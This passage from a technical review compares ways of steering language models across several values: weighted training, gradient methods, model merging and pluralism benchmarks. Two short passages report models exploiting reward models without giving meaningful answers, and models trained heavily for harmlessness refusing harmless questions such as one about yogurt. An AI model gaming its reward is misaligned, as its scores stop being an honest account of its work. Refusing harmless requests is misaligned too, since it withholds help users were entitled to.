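Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that the measurements work for human-scored data but not for AI-scored data. They suggest that GPT-4's scores follow length more closely than human scores do, which could teach a model to write too much. But the study had only one dataset of each kind, and training on the two datasets used different base models (Llama 2 7B and Alpaca 7B, both from 2023) and different numbers of steps. The researchers also trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs.

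They also tried training the second reward model only on pairs where the objectives disagreed. For instruction-following, this nearly produced a trade-off: at two weights, instruction-following improved slightly and helpfulness fell slightly. The answers also shrank from over 700 words to between 212 and 270, so length may again explain part of the difference.

### Trained fronts and prompted fronts

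*MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) compared training with prompting on Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025. The study varied the weights on helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2 and scored the answers with two reward models. The trained models' scores formed smooth, evenly spaced fronts. Stating the weights in the prompt produced higher scores, but they were unevenly spaced, so a user couldn't rely on a small change in the weights to cause a small change in the answers.

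Surprisingly, prompts scored higher even though the training used the same two reward models as the test. Luo and colleagues suggest this happened because the training and test questions differed too much. They also found that trained models sometimes exploited the reward models without writing a meaningful answer, so even their lower scores may overstate the quality of their answers.

Lee and colleagues found that prompts alone barely changed the answers of a model based on Llama 2 7B. After they trained it to follow weights for harmlessness and helpfulness, the same kind of prompt for humour and helpfulness moved its scores over a range four to five times as wide. The two studies' results may differ mainly because of their base models, so comparisons that use only old models will probably overstate the need for training.

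MATO is meant to combine the strengths of both approaches without training. It runs the model with a separate prompt for each objective and mixes the next-word probabilities according to the user's weights. As the answer grows, MATO shifts weight toward whichever objective is falling behind. Its front was higher than those of the trained models and better spaced than those of the other prompt-based methods. However, generation took about three times as long per word fragment as with ordinary trained models.

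The shifting weights can work against the user's request. The adjusted weight for each objective is proportional to w × e^(−R/τ), where w is the weight the user requested, R is a running estimate of how well the answer already meets that objective, and τ = 1. If a user asks for 80% helpfulness and 20% humour, and R is 1 point higher for helpfulness than for humour, the weights become about 60% and 40%. An evaluator should therefore test uneven requests as well as equal ones.

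### Training on the worst-served weights

When one model has to handle every set of weights, the developer must decide how often each set appears in training. Lee and colleagues found that no fixed choice worked for every pair of rewards. Of three options, using mostly balanced weights gave the best results for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humour and helpfulness.

After each batch, an adversary in MAESTRO increases how often training uses the weights for which the model currently earns the lowest weighted reward. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the return at the weights where the model performed worst was 0.760, compared with 0.407 for the next best method. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 101.94 for eleven separate models.

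Some weights may earn a low reward because their objectives are harder, not because training has neglected them. The adversary could then direct training toward weights where little improvement is possible. Comparing each reward with that of a model trained only for those weights would show how much improvement is still possible.

The same comparison helps to explain why changing the weights sometimes has little effect. When the objectives were summary quality and faithfulness to the original text, MAESTRO gave nearly identical answers whatever the weights. Even separately trained models differed only slightly, so the likely reason is that the two objectives don't conflict, rather than that steering failed.

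Scores from the training reward models can also hide bad behaviour. With a high weight on harmlessness, models trained on one dataset refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, while one not used in training penalized them.

### Methods meant to reduce interference

GAPO uses each objective's gradient, which is the direction of change in the model's weights that raises that objective fastest. In this invented example, a model has only two weights, and the gradients are (4, 0) for objective A and (−1, 1) for objective B. An update changes each objective by the inner product of the update and that objective's gradient, multiplied by a small step size that the table leaves out.

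| Update | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two gradients | +6.0 | −1.0 |
| Shortest weighted average | +0.62 | +0.62 |
| GAPO | +0.59 | +0.21 |
| GAPO with user weights of 90% and 10% | +3.3 | −0.76 |

The plain average of the gradients makes objective B worse even though other updates would improve both objectives. The shortest weighted average improves both by the same amount, which is inefficient if one objective is already close to its best. GAPO first scales the gradients (to equal length in its simplest version) and then finds the shortest weighted average, so the objective with the longer gradient improves more.

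If B's gradient were (−1, 0), any small update from that point that improved A would damage B. Otherwise, GAPO's updates improve both objectives in theory. Li and colleagues calculated the gradients only for the model's last layer to save memory, so the guarantee is approximate in practice.

The last row shows the version of GAPO that lets users choose the weights. This version multiplies the scaled gradients by those weights and adds them, so it no longer guarantees protection for both objectives.

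Tan and colleagues argue that refusing any loss on any objective can leave training stuck, because a temporary fall in one objective may lead to a model that is better on all of them. Their method, Pareto-lenient consensus, shrinks the penalty for harming one objective when the others gain. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness each have a weight of 0.5, and a choice of words scores 1 point above what was expected on helpfulness and 3 points below on harmlessness. The ordinary weighted total is −1, so training would discourage that choice. With their listed leniency setting of 0.5, the harmlessness penalty shrinks to 24% of its original size and the total becomes +0.14, so training would encourage it.

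In their tests, this didn't make the final model more harmful than its rivals. With equal weights on Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 5.71 out of 10 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness when rated by a judge model, compared with 5.18 and 8.87 for GAPO. It also scored higher on harmlessness in the judge's ratings than either of two models trained on a single objective. But under the reward model for harmlessness, it scored 0.18, while one of those two models scored 1.12. So whether the method sacrificed any harmlessness depends on which scorer is used.

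*OrthAlign* (2025) tries to prevent interference by training each objective in a separate, perpendicular part of the model's weight matrices. It searches for how much of a matrix it can use for a new preference while keeping the reward on a set of safe prompts within a tolerance. Its tests cover at most three objectives. As with steering directions, making the weight changes perpendicular doesn't guarantee that their effects on the model's answers stay separate.

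### Values missing from the plot

A plot of helpfulness against harmlessness can't show a change in accuracy, political views or concern for future generations. The whole front could move up and to the right while the models became less accurate. Lee et al. and Tan et al. added humour as a third objective in some tests, but this extends the check by only one value.

In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the model was asked which animals to hunt for fun. With equal weights, it named several animals and advised the user to check local laws and get a licence. It refused to answer when all the weight was on harmlessness. The plot would show more harmlessness and less helpfulness, but not the loss of the legal and safety advice.

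Developers can protect a value more directly by setting a minimum for it. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to maximize one objective while keeping the others above chosen thresholds. In a toy problem with a known Pareto front, this method came close to the front, while training on weighted sums missed large parts of it. Minimums also fit many requests better than weights do. Someone who wants more attention to social justice may struggle to choose a weight for it, but can easily say that accuracy must not fall. The developer still has to name and measure every value that needs protection.

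Some of the missing measurements would require no new training or answers. HelpSteer has five attributes, and Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model on two of them, leaving three untargeted. Their word counts already suggest one side effect. The models trained for helpfulness and correctness wrote 257 to 348 words on average, up from 202, although neither objective calls for longer answers. ArmoRM can score all five attributes, and the main HelpSteer experiment produced 27 models with 400 answers each. Scoring the three remaining attributes for each model would mean computing 27 × 400 × 3 = 32,400 scores.

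## Testing merged models and mixed adapters

A merged model, or soup, is a weighted average of models trained from the same starting model, one for each preference:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λₙθₙ

Here θᵢ is the full list of weights in the model for preference i, and the λ's are mixing coefficients that add up to 1. If a weight is 0.20 in a social-justice model and 0.30 in a cost model, it becomes 0.23 in a 70/30 merge.

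The method relies on an assumption called linear mode connectivity. As Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, define it, a merge should score at least as well on each reward Rₖ as the weighted average of the separate models' scores:

Rₖ(λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ) ≥ λ₁Rₖ(θ₁) + … + λₙRₖ(θₙ)

If two models score 8 and 4 on fairness, their half-and-half merge should score at least 6. Rame and colleagues treat this as a working hypothesis. It depends on both models starting from the same one, which keeps their weights close together after training, and it fails for models trained from scratch. It also covers only the rewards used to train the models, not other values.

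### Why half of each model may not give half of each behaviour

Suppose a single weight θ sets the probability p that an answer mentions construction costs, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). One model has θ = −2 and mentions costs 12% of the time. Another has θ = 6 and mentions them 99.8% of the time. Averaging their probabilities gives 56%, but averaging their weights gives θ = 2, so the merged model mentions costs 88% of the time.

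The difference nearly disappears when the models are close. With θ = 1.8 and θ = 2.2, both kinds of averaging give 88%. Rame and colleagues show that the gap shrinks roughly with the square of the distance between the models. In one of their tests, averaging the outputs worked better than averaging the weights, but it takes twice the computation because both models have to run.

The effect of merging LoRA adapters also depends on how the developer averages them. A LoRA adapter changes the model by adding the product of two matrices, B and A, to its weights. Suppose each matrix is a single number, and one adapter has B = 1 and A = 1 while another has B = −1 and A = −1. Both add 1 to the model's weight. Averaging the two products correctly gives 1, but if the developer averages the B's and the A's separately, both averages are 0 and the merged adapter does nothing. Evaluators should therefore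 record which method the developer used.

Even a correct average may not be the best compromise. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two weights, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The table shows the results for a user who cares about both rewards equally. The fourth row is an addition to their example.

| Model | (x, y) | r₁ | r₂ | Average |
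|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for r₁ | (1, 1) | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Best for r₂ | (3, −1) | −8 | 0 | −4 |
| 50/50 merge | (2, 0) | −2 | −5 | −3.5 |
| 29/71 merge | (2.43, −0.43) | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.86 |
| Best for the average | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.6 |

The second reward is more sensitive to y, so a merge that leans toward the second model works better for a user with equal priorities. The best possible result isn't on the line between the two models, so no merge reaches it. *RecSoup* (2026) found a similar problem in recommender systems, where using people's preference weights directly as mixing coefficients gave a lower hypervolume than learning the coefficients.

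Xie and colleagues solve this by training each model on a mixture of the rewards before merging. In the example, they train one model on a 60/40 mixture and the other on a 40/60 mixture, and the average of the two is at (2, −0.58), almost exactly the best point. But ordinary averages of these two models can't serve a user who wants a 90/10 mixture.

Rame and colleagues derived a limit on how much merging can lose when rewards have this simple quadratic shape. Suppose that the user has equal priorities and that each model scores D points lower on the other model's reward than the model trained for it. The best merge then falls short of the best possible model by at most

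(D/4) × ((M − 1)/(M + 1))²

M is the largest ratio between the two rewards' sensitivities to the same weight. The loss is at most 3% of D when M is 2, but can reach 17% when M is 10. Merging is therefore riskier when the preferences depend on the model's weights in very different ways.

### Rewarded Soups

Rame and colleagues tested merging on language, image and robot-walking tasks. In one language task, they trained one adapter for LLaMA-7B, a small 2023 model, to write complete news summaries, and another to write factually accurate ones. They then compared merges of the two adapters with models trained on weighted sums of the completeness and accuracy rewards.

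The two Pareto fronts had similar shapes. Rame and colleagues measured hypervolume as the area that a front fails to cover, so lower is better. On news summaries, merging scored 0.367 and training on weighted rewards scored 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts, merging scored 1.176 and training on weighted rewards scored 1.186. Merging therefore did about as well with only two training runs. The news result held when the researchers trained the models for twice as long.

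Their image-captioning test comes closest to measuring spillover. They trained five models, each on a different metric for comparing a caption with captions written by people. They then merged one to five of them and scored the results on all five metrics, including those that no model in the merge had trained on. Training on the METEOR metric made the other scores worse, so the separate models did have side effects. Each added model widened the range of metrics on which the merge did well. The five-way merge beat the starting model on every metric except the one the starting model had originally been optimized for.

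This is encouraging, but the five metrics all reward similarity to human captions and are probably much more compatible with each other than fairness and cost are. A test that merged four chatbot models has the same problem, because all four reward models judged whether an answer was adequate.

Merging worked less well when the rewards conflicted. In a test on finding objects in images, training on small objects made the model worse at finding large ones. An equal merge of models for small, medium and large objects only matched the starting model, losing the benefits of training along with the side effects. In image generation, results also got worse when the researchers added a reward that conflicted with image quality.

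### Personalized Soups

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, applied merging to users' preferences about how a chatbot writes. They used three dimensions with two options each:

- Expertise: suitable for an elementary school student, or only for a PhD student in the field.
- Informativeness: concise, or with full background information.
- Style: friendly and funny, or unfriendly.

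They trained an adapter for each of the six options, using GPT-4 to label the preferred answers. A user picks one option from each of the three dimensions, which gives eight possible combinations, and the method merges the matching adapters.

The evaluation compared answers from two methods at a time, on 50 prompts for each combination. A judge decided which answer was better on each of the three requested preferences, and the method that won on more preferences won the comparison. The table shows each method's average win rate against the other five, ignoring ties.

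| Method | GPT-4 as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no preferences given | 44.0% | 42.4% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Preferences stated in a prompt | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Trained to imitate preferred answers | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on all eight combinations | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Merged adapters | 55.2% | 55.3% |

GPT-4 ranked merging first, while people preferred reinforcement learning on the full combinations. Merging won 53.0% of direct comparisons against this method when GPT-4 judged, but 43.8% when people did. The human result deserves more weight because GPT-4 had also labelled the training data. The paper's appendix gives different human win rates for several other pairs of methods, but the same rate for this pair.

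These win rates can hide interference between the merged adapters. If an answer is better on expertise and style but much too long for a user who asked for concision, it still wins the comparison by two to one.

Every merge included an option from each of the three dimensions, so Jang and colleagues couldn't measure changes in a preference that a merge left out. They did test one quality that no adapter was trained for, by asking GPT-4 which answers were better in general. The merged models did about as well as the starting model, while prompting did much worse. Ordinary RLHF did best, which isn't surprising, because its training rewarded answers that GPT-4 preferred in general.

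A measure of general helpfulness can miss specific damage. The paper prints merged models' answers when asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb. The answer from the elementary, concise and sassy version is that it is "not a fruit", and another answer is that bananas have no seeds and so aren't fruits in the traditional sense. A small model from 2023 may have made such mistakes anyway, so an evaluator would need to compare the merged models with the starting model and the separate adapters to find out whether merging caused them. An evaluator could also use the same adapters to test for spillover between the dimensions, for example by merging only the expertise and style adapters and checking whether the answers get longer.

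### Reusing trained models for new weights

Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether merging can fill the gaps between models that a developer has already trained. They used MODPO to train versions of Alpaca-7B with weights on helpfulness of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, with the rest of the weight on harmlessness. They then tried to serve users who wanted weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and compared three options:

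- train a new model at the requested weight
- use the trained model with the nearest weight
- merge the two neighbouring adapters half and half.

The table lists each model's average helpfulness and harm scores, in that order, from two reward models on 700 test prompts. Higher helpfulness and lower harm are better.

| Requested weight on helpfulness | Trained directly | Nearest model | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
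| 0.1 | −0.22 / 2.53 | −2.24 / −2.37 | −0.90 / −0.29 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 / 5.54 | 0.99 / 2.10 | 1.41 / 4.37 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 / 7.94 | 2.42 / 5.82 | 3.51 / 8.09 |
| 0.7 | 3.54 / 10.58 | 4.47 / 9.86 | 5.09 / 10.86 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 / 11.97 | 5.80 / 11.76 | 6.81 / 12.42 |

Tsoi and Dönmez judged the two shortcuts by how far their scores were from those of the directly trained model. Excluding the 0.5 target, the average gap for merging was 1.11 in helpfulness and 1.18 in harm, compared with 1.06 and 2.32 for the nearest model. With a smaller set of trained models, at 0, 0.5 and 1, the nearest model's gaps were 2.01 and 2.79. Tsoi and Dönmez excluded 0.5 because the smaller set already included a model trained at that weight. Merging came very close to direct training at 0.5, so including all five targets lowers its average helpfulness gap to 0.90, below the nearest model's 1.06.

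The comparison puts the nearest model at a disadvantage. Every target is exactly halfway between two trained models, and the researchers always used the one with less weight on helpfulness as the nearest. Choosing the other one would have reduced the average gap in harm to 0.78 but raised the gap in helpfulness to 2.10. Merging would still have had the smallest gap overall.

A larger problem is that the directly trained models were sometimes poor references. At 0.7 and 0.9, the nearest model was both more helpful and less harmful than the one trained for the requested weight. At 0.3, the merge beat direct training on both scores. So at three of the five targets, differing from the directly trained model was partly an advantage. The study trained each model only once, so random variation between runs could explain these results. An evaluator should train the reference several times and report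 both how far the merge is from it and whether the merge is better or worse.

Each merge's scores fell between those of its two neighbours, so there was no sign of a sudden failure. But neighbouring models are an easy case because their training was so similar. The study didn't merge the two extreme models, try other mixing coefficients or score any quality besides helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Training adapters to be mixed

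In the soups described so far, the adapters never meet during training. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, instead train all the adapters together, as parts of a changing mixture. Their method, LambdaMix, has one adapter per objective and calculates each weight matrix as

W = W₀ + c(λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂)

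W₀ is the frozen original matrix and c is a constant. The formula adds the products of the adapter matrices, which avoids the cancellation problem described earlier.

Each training step starts with a choice of user priorities, such as 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness. LambdaMix mixes the adapters in those proportions, and the mixed model generates eight answers to each prompt. Reward models score every answer on both objectives. The method puts the two sets of scores on a common scale, combines them using the same weights, and updates both adapters. Training begins with equal priorities and gradually includes more extreme ones.

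Karouzos and Aletras tested each method at 11 settings, from all the weight on harmlessness to all of it on helpfulness. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from 2026. Higher hypervolume is better. Each objective could reverse at any of the ten steps between settings.

| Method | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span | Reversals (helpfulness, harmlessness) |
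|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.8735 | 1.931 | 1.982 | 1, 0 |
| Trained to follow weights in the prompt | 0.7760 | 0.300 | 0.379 | 3, 2 |
| Expert routing | 0.7602 | 0.823 | 0.740 | 5, 3 |
| Plain merging | 0.7426 | 0.510 | 0.726 | 3, 1 |
| DARE merging | 0.7445 | 0.517 | 0.673 | 2, 0 |
| TIES merging | 0.7382 | 0.404 | 0.468 | 3, 2 |
| Original model | 0.6850 | 0 | 0 | none |

LambdaMix had the best front and responded most strongly to the weights. Training it took 32,000 sampled answers, compared with 64,000 for the two separate adapters used in merging. DARE and TIES are meant to reduce interference between merged models. DARE randomly removes most of the changes from training and enlarges the rest, while TIES resolves cases where two models change the same weight in opposite directions. Neither improved much on plain merging here.

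The researchers also tried adding the two separate adapters without requiring the coefficients to sum to 1. Of 25 combinations, one was best on both objectives, with a hypervolume of 0.7598. Helpfulness and harmlessness therefore conflicted very little among these merges, and some of the reversals may have occurred because the coefficients had hardly any trade-off to control.

To find out why LambdaMix worked, Karouzos and Aletras trained versions with the same architecture but held the adapter mixture, the reward weights or both fixed. They then tested every version at the same 11 mixtures.

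| What varied in training | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture and reward weights | 0.8735 | 1.931 | 1.982 |
| Mixture only | 0.8144 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Reward weights only | 0.7960 | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Neither | 0.8203 | 0.117 | 0.169 |

The model responded strongly to the weights only when both varied together. The version that varied neither was barely steerable, but it still had a higher hypervolume than any rival method and accounts for nearly half of LambdaMix's lead over the prompt-based model. Something else in the setup, such as having two adapters instead of one, must explain that part of the lead.

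LambdaMix didn't score highest in every test. On Olmo 3 7B, another open model, expert routing had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix (0.7844 compared with 0.7625) and wider spans (6.11 and 6.64 compared with 3.74 and 4.94). Expert routing trains a separate adapter for each objective, merges them into a third, and then trains a small network to choose among all three. It needs three times as many sampled answers as LambdaMix. Expert routing also scored higher on Olmo in a test with maths problems and formatting instructions, at 0.5581 compared with 0.5291.

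Plain merging worked much better on Olmo than on Qwen. On Olmo, it had no reversals and its spans were 2.95 and 3.84, although its hypervolume was only 0.6239. Olmo started with a much lower hypervolume than Qwen (0.3669 compared with 0.6850), so training may have had more room to separate the two objectives. Merging methods therefore need to be tested separately on each model.

Plain merging achieved a higher hypervolume (0.4193) than the standard version of LambdaMix (0.3858) on one Qwen3.5-9B task, rewriting comments to hide personal details without changing too many words. LambdaMix reached 0.4378 when the researchers stopped putting the rewards on a common scale, but this change lowered its hypervolume on the model's other two tasks.

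Individual answers can also differ from the pattern in the averages. For a question about manipulative marketing techniques, the harmlessness score was 10.6 with no weight on helpfulness, 5.8 with equal weights and 7.8 with all the weight on helpfulness. The evaluator should therefore count reversals for single questions as well as for the averages.

Joint training also changes the effect of a zero weight. In a soup, an adapter with zero weight has no effect on the merge. In LambdaMix, the helpfulness adapter has also learned from harmlessness rewards, so setting the harmlessness coefficient to zero doesn't remove all of that objective's influence. The evaluator can measure this influence by comparing the helpfulness adapter with one trained on helpfulness alone.

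### Scoring values outside the merge

A test for spillover should include values that have no weight in the merge, and it should separate side effects that come from the individual models from those that merging creates:

1. Score the starting model and each separately trained model on every value, including values that none of them trained on.
2. Use the mixing coefficients to calculate the weighted average of the separate models' scores on each value.
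3. Score the merge on the same values and questions.
4. Subtract the weighted average from the merge's score. A negative result means that merging lowered the value by more than the separate models would predict.

In this invented example, a developer merges a social-justice model and a cost model half and half. Neither trained on accuracy.

| Model | Social justice | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
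| Starting model | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Social-justice model | 8.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Cost model | 4.5 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | 6.25 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| Actual merge | 6.4 | 6.1 | 5.9 |

The merged model does slightly better than predicted on both requested values, so a plot of social justice against cost would make the merge look successful. But accuracy falls by 1.1 points from the starting model. The separate models account for 0.3 points of this loss, and merging adds the other 0.8. The developer could reduce the 0.3-point loss by training the separate models more carefully, but reducing the 0.8-point loss requires a different way of combining them.

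Merging can also raise scores because averaging several models tends to cancel random errors from training, regardless of which preferences they were trained on. Rame and colleagues suggest this is why their merges sometimes beat models trained on weighted rewards. As a control, the evaluator can merge two models trained on the same preference with different random seeds. If accuracy rises by 0.2 in that merge, a similar rise from merging models trained on different preferences isn't evidence that the two preferences work well together.

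### Adding more preferences

The evaluator should repeat the test as the number of merged preferences grows, because the studies above provide little evidence about merging many at once. Tsoi and Dönmez and the LambdaMix study used two objectives each. Rame and colleagues merged up to five models, but with similar rewards. Jang and colleagues added two new styles, sassy and sarcastic, raising the number of possible combinations from eight to 16. GPT-4 preferred the merged adapters to reinforcement learning on all 16 combinations in 59.1% of comparisons, up from 53.0% with the original eight. But each merge still contained only three adapters, so this shows that merging works well when there are more preferences to choose from, not that it can combine more of them at once.

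Scores on the requested values will usually fall as a merge includes more adapters, even if the adapters don't interfere with each other. With ten equal coefficients that add up to 1, an adapter that raises its value by 3 points on its own should raise it by only about 0.3 points in the merge. The evaluator can separate this dilution from interference by plotting the gap between actual and predicted scores against the number of adapters. The gap will stay near zero if the adapters are only being diluted and grow if they are interfering. A developer could counter dilution by using coefficients that add up to more than 1, but this moves the model further from its starting point, where averaging is less predictable.

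Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten preferences can be combined with equal weights in 1,023 ways, and unequal weights add many more. A smaller design adds the preferences one at a time in five random orders, which takes at most 51 different models, including the ten single-preference ones. With 100 questions and ten values, evaluating these models and the starting model would require 52,000 scores. Using several orders matters because one incompatible adapter could cause a sudden drop that looks like an effect of the number of preferences.

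The evaluator can also include unrequested values as objectives when searching for merge coefficients. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) treats choosing a merge as a search for a Pareto front. It notes that the objectives can include criteria that none of the source models were trained on, although its experiments use one objective per model. A developer could include accuracy in such a search and reject any merge whose accuracy falls below a minimum. If every merge fails, the developer will have to retrain the adapters or offer fewer combinations.

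## Checking the range of views and the match to populations

The tests so far check how a model responds when asked for a particular perspective, but many users don't ask for one. A model may argue well for each of the three positions on car-free streets when told which to take, but recommend exemptions every time someone simply asks what the city should do, leaving out the other two reasonable views.

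A model's answers can also come in the wrong proportions. Suppose a city has equal numbers of cyclists and drivers, and 80% of the cyclists and 20% of the drivers want more car-free streets. The model answers yes 80% of the time when steered toward cyclists and 20% when steered toward drivers, so it passes the steering test perfectly. But when the prompt mentions no group, it answers yes 95% of the time, although only half the residents agree.

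Damage to unsteered answers is mainly a risk of methods that change the model's weights, such as reward training, merging and adapters. An evaluator can look for it in three steps:

1. Ask the original model contested questions without steering, and record which reasonable views it covers and how often it gives each answer.
2. Repeat this with the trained or merged model, using the same wording, sampling settings and scorer.
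3. Steer the new model toward each group that has survey data, and compare its answers with that group's own.

Training has narrowed the range of views if coverage drops from the first step to the second, and has distorted their proportions if the distance from the population grows.

Steered answers need a different standard. Someone who asks for more emphasis on fairness has accepted a narrower answer, but probably not one that omits construction costs. The evaluator can list in advance the views a steered answer must still include.

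### Collecting views and scoring coverage

To measure coverage, an evaluator needs a list of reasonable views. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping similar answers, and then polling again to find out which answers enough people consider reasonable. The main benchmark for Overton pluralism, OvertonBench, follows the first part of this plan. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of the benchmark's 60 questions, 15 are political and 45 are about everyday values, such as whether piracy is theft. Each person answered three, so about 60 people answered each question.

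For each question, participants wrote a short statement of their own view and voted on at least ten other people's statements. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how well answers from eight models represented their view. An algorithm grouped people who had voted alike. A model covers a group's view if the group's average rating of its answer is at least 4. The model's score is the share of views it covers, averaged over the questions. A weighted version weights each view by its group's share of participants.

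On gun control, the algorithm found six groups. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the views of two, one that wanted stricter laws (61% of participants) and one with a mixed position (5%), so it scored 2/6 = 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted by group size. The other seven models covered none.

The table shows the scores after an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions.

| Model | All questions | All questions, weighted | Political | Everyday values |
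|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

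These models are one to two years old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. An answer that covered exactly one view per question would average 0.17. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it gives a score of only 0.69. On the weighted measure, a hypothetical model that covered only the largest group on every question would score 0.524, higher than every real model except DeepSeek V3.

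The models' ranking is less informative than the overall level of their scores. In the unweighted scores, only Gemma differed significantly from the average. DeepSeek V3 came last on political questions and first on everyday ones, so an evaluator who tests only one kind of question could easily misjudge a model. Each model's difference from the average had a margin of error of about 0.03 to 0.04, so a drop of 0.02 after training would not be evidence of harm, even with all 60 questions.

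### What a coverage score leaves out

OvertonBench has no second poll on which views are reasonable, so one person's unusual opinion can count as much as the majority's. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick each covered four of eight views and scored 0.5. Claude's four views belonged to 7% of the participants, or about one person each, while Llama's four included the majority view and accounted for 86%. An evaluator should report both the unweighted score and one weighted by group size, because the unweighted score gives tiny groups too much importance and the weighted score barely changes when a minority view disappears.

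The groups also overlap. Participants approved of 85% of the statements by other members of their own group and 49% of the statements by people outside it. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares a model's outputs with individual people's responses instead of grouping them.

Coverage can also rise because a model lists more views, including ones that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity, the share of the model's views that people support. If people support four views and an answer presents three of them plus two that nobody supports, its coverage is 3/4 = 0.75 and its validity is 3/5 = 0.60. OvertonBench doesn't measure validity.

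A model's coverage score can stay the same while the views it covers change. If a model covers views 1 and 2 before training, and views 2 and 3 afterwards, its score is the same, but people who hold view 1 are no longer represented. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) criticises existing Overton measures for not discussing which topics models leave out. In a before-and-after test, the evaluator can solve this by listing the views lost and gained. The list should also show who holds each view. Wu and Bodhwani's review found four eligible papers on Overton pluralism, and none measured coverage separately for countries or subgroups.

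Repeating a study with 1,208 people after every training run would be slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings. They gave it each person's written view and some of that person's ratings of other answers. Its average error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale, only slightly lower than the 0.70 from averaging the person's ratings of the other seven models.

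The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and predicted model scores. This overstates the agreement because the researchers replaced the human ratings for one model at a time, leaving human ratings for the other seven on both sides of each comparison. Comparing all eight predicted scores in the paper's table with the human scores gives a rank correlation of 0.26. Most of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without it, the correlation is 0.68.

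The same judge later scored three newer models on the political questions, from 0.188 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.348 for Grok-4. One large error among eight models makes such rankings unreliable. A developer could use the judge to choose which versions to test on people, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, but it isn't reliable enough to show that training preserved the range of views.

### Measuring the distance from a population

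For distributional pluralism, the evaluator compares the shares of each answer. Total variation, or half the sum of the absolute differences, is the amount of probability that has to move to make the model's distribution equal to the population's. The Jensen–Shannon distance compares each distribution with the average of the two. If P is the human distribution, Q is the model's and M = (P + Q)/2, then

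JS divergence = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

JS distance = √(JS divergence)

Each sum runs over the possible answers, and an answer with zero probability adds nothing to its sum. Both distances range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common.

Model A in this table comes from an example by Wu and Bodhwani, and Model B is an addition.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Total variation | JS distance |
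|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 20% | 10% | | |
| Model A | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For Model A, total variation is ½ × (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.10. The JS distance uses the average of the two distributions, which is 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. The sum for people is 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.25) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.05) = 0.036, and the sum for the model is 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.25) = 0.079. Half the total is 0.057, and its square root is 0.24.

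Total variation gives the two models the same score, although Model A never gives an answer that one person in ten chose. The JS distance penalises this more heavily, but a reader who sees only 0.24 can't tell that an answer is missing. Evaluators should list missing answers separately. They should also say whether they report the JS divergence or the JS distance, because the same result is 0.057 as a divergence and 0.24 as a distance.

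The human figures contain errors too. If half of a population chooses A and a survey asks 100 people, a model that gives A exactly 50% will still differ from the survey by about 4 percentage points on average. An evaluator can measure the model's answers by the probabilities of the first word, the shares in a set of sampled answers, or the model's own estimate of the percentages. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating these measures as interchangeable. An evaluator who switches between them after training can't tell whether a change came from the training or from the switch.

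### Perfect matches that hide errors

Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a model that swaps the answers of two equal-sized groups. With A and B as the possible answers, both distances show a perfect match overall.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
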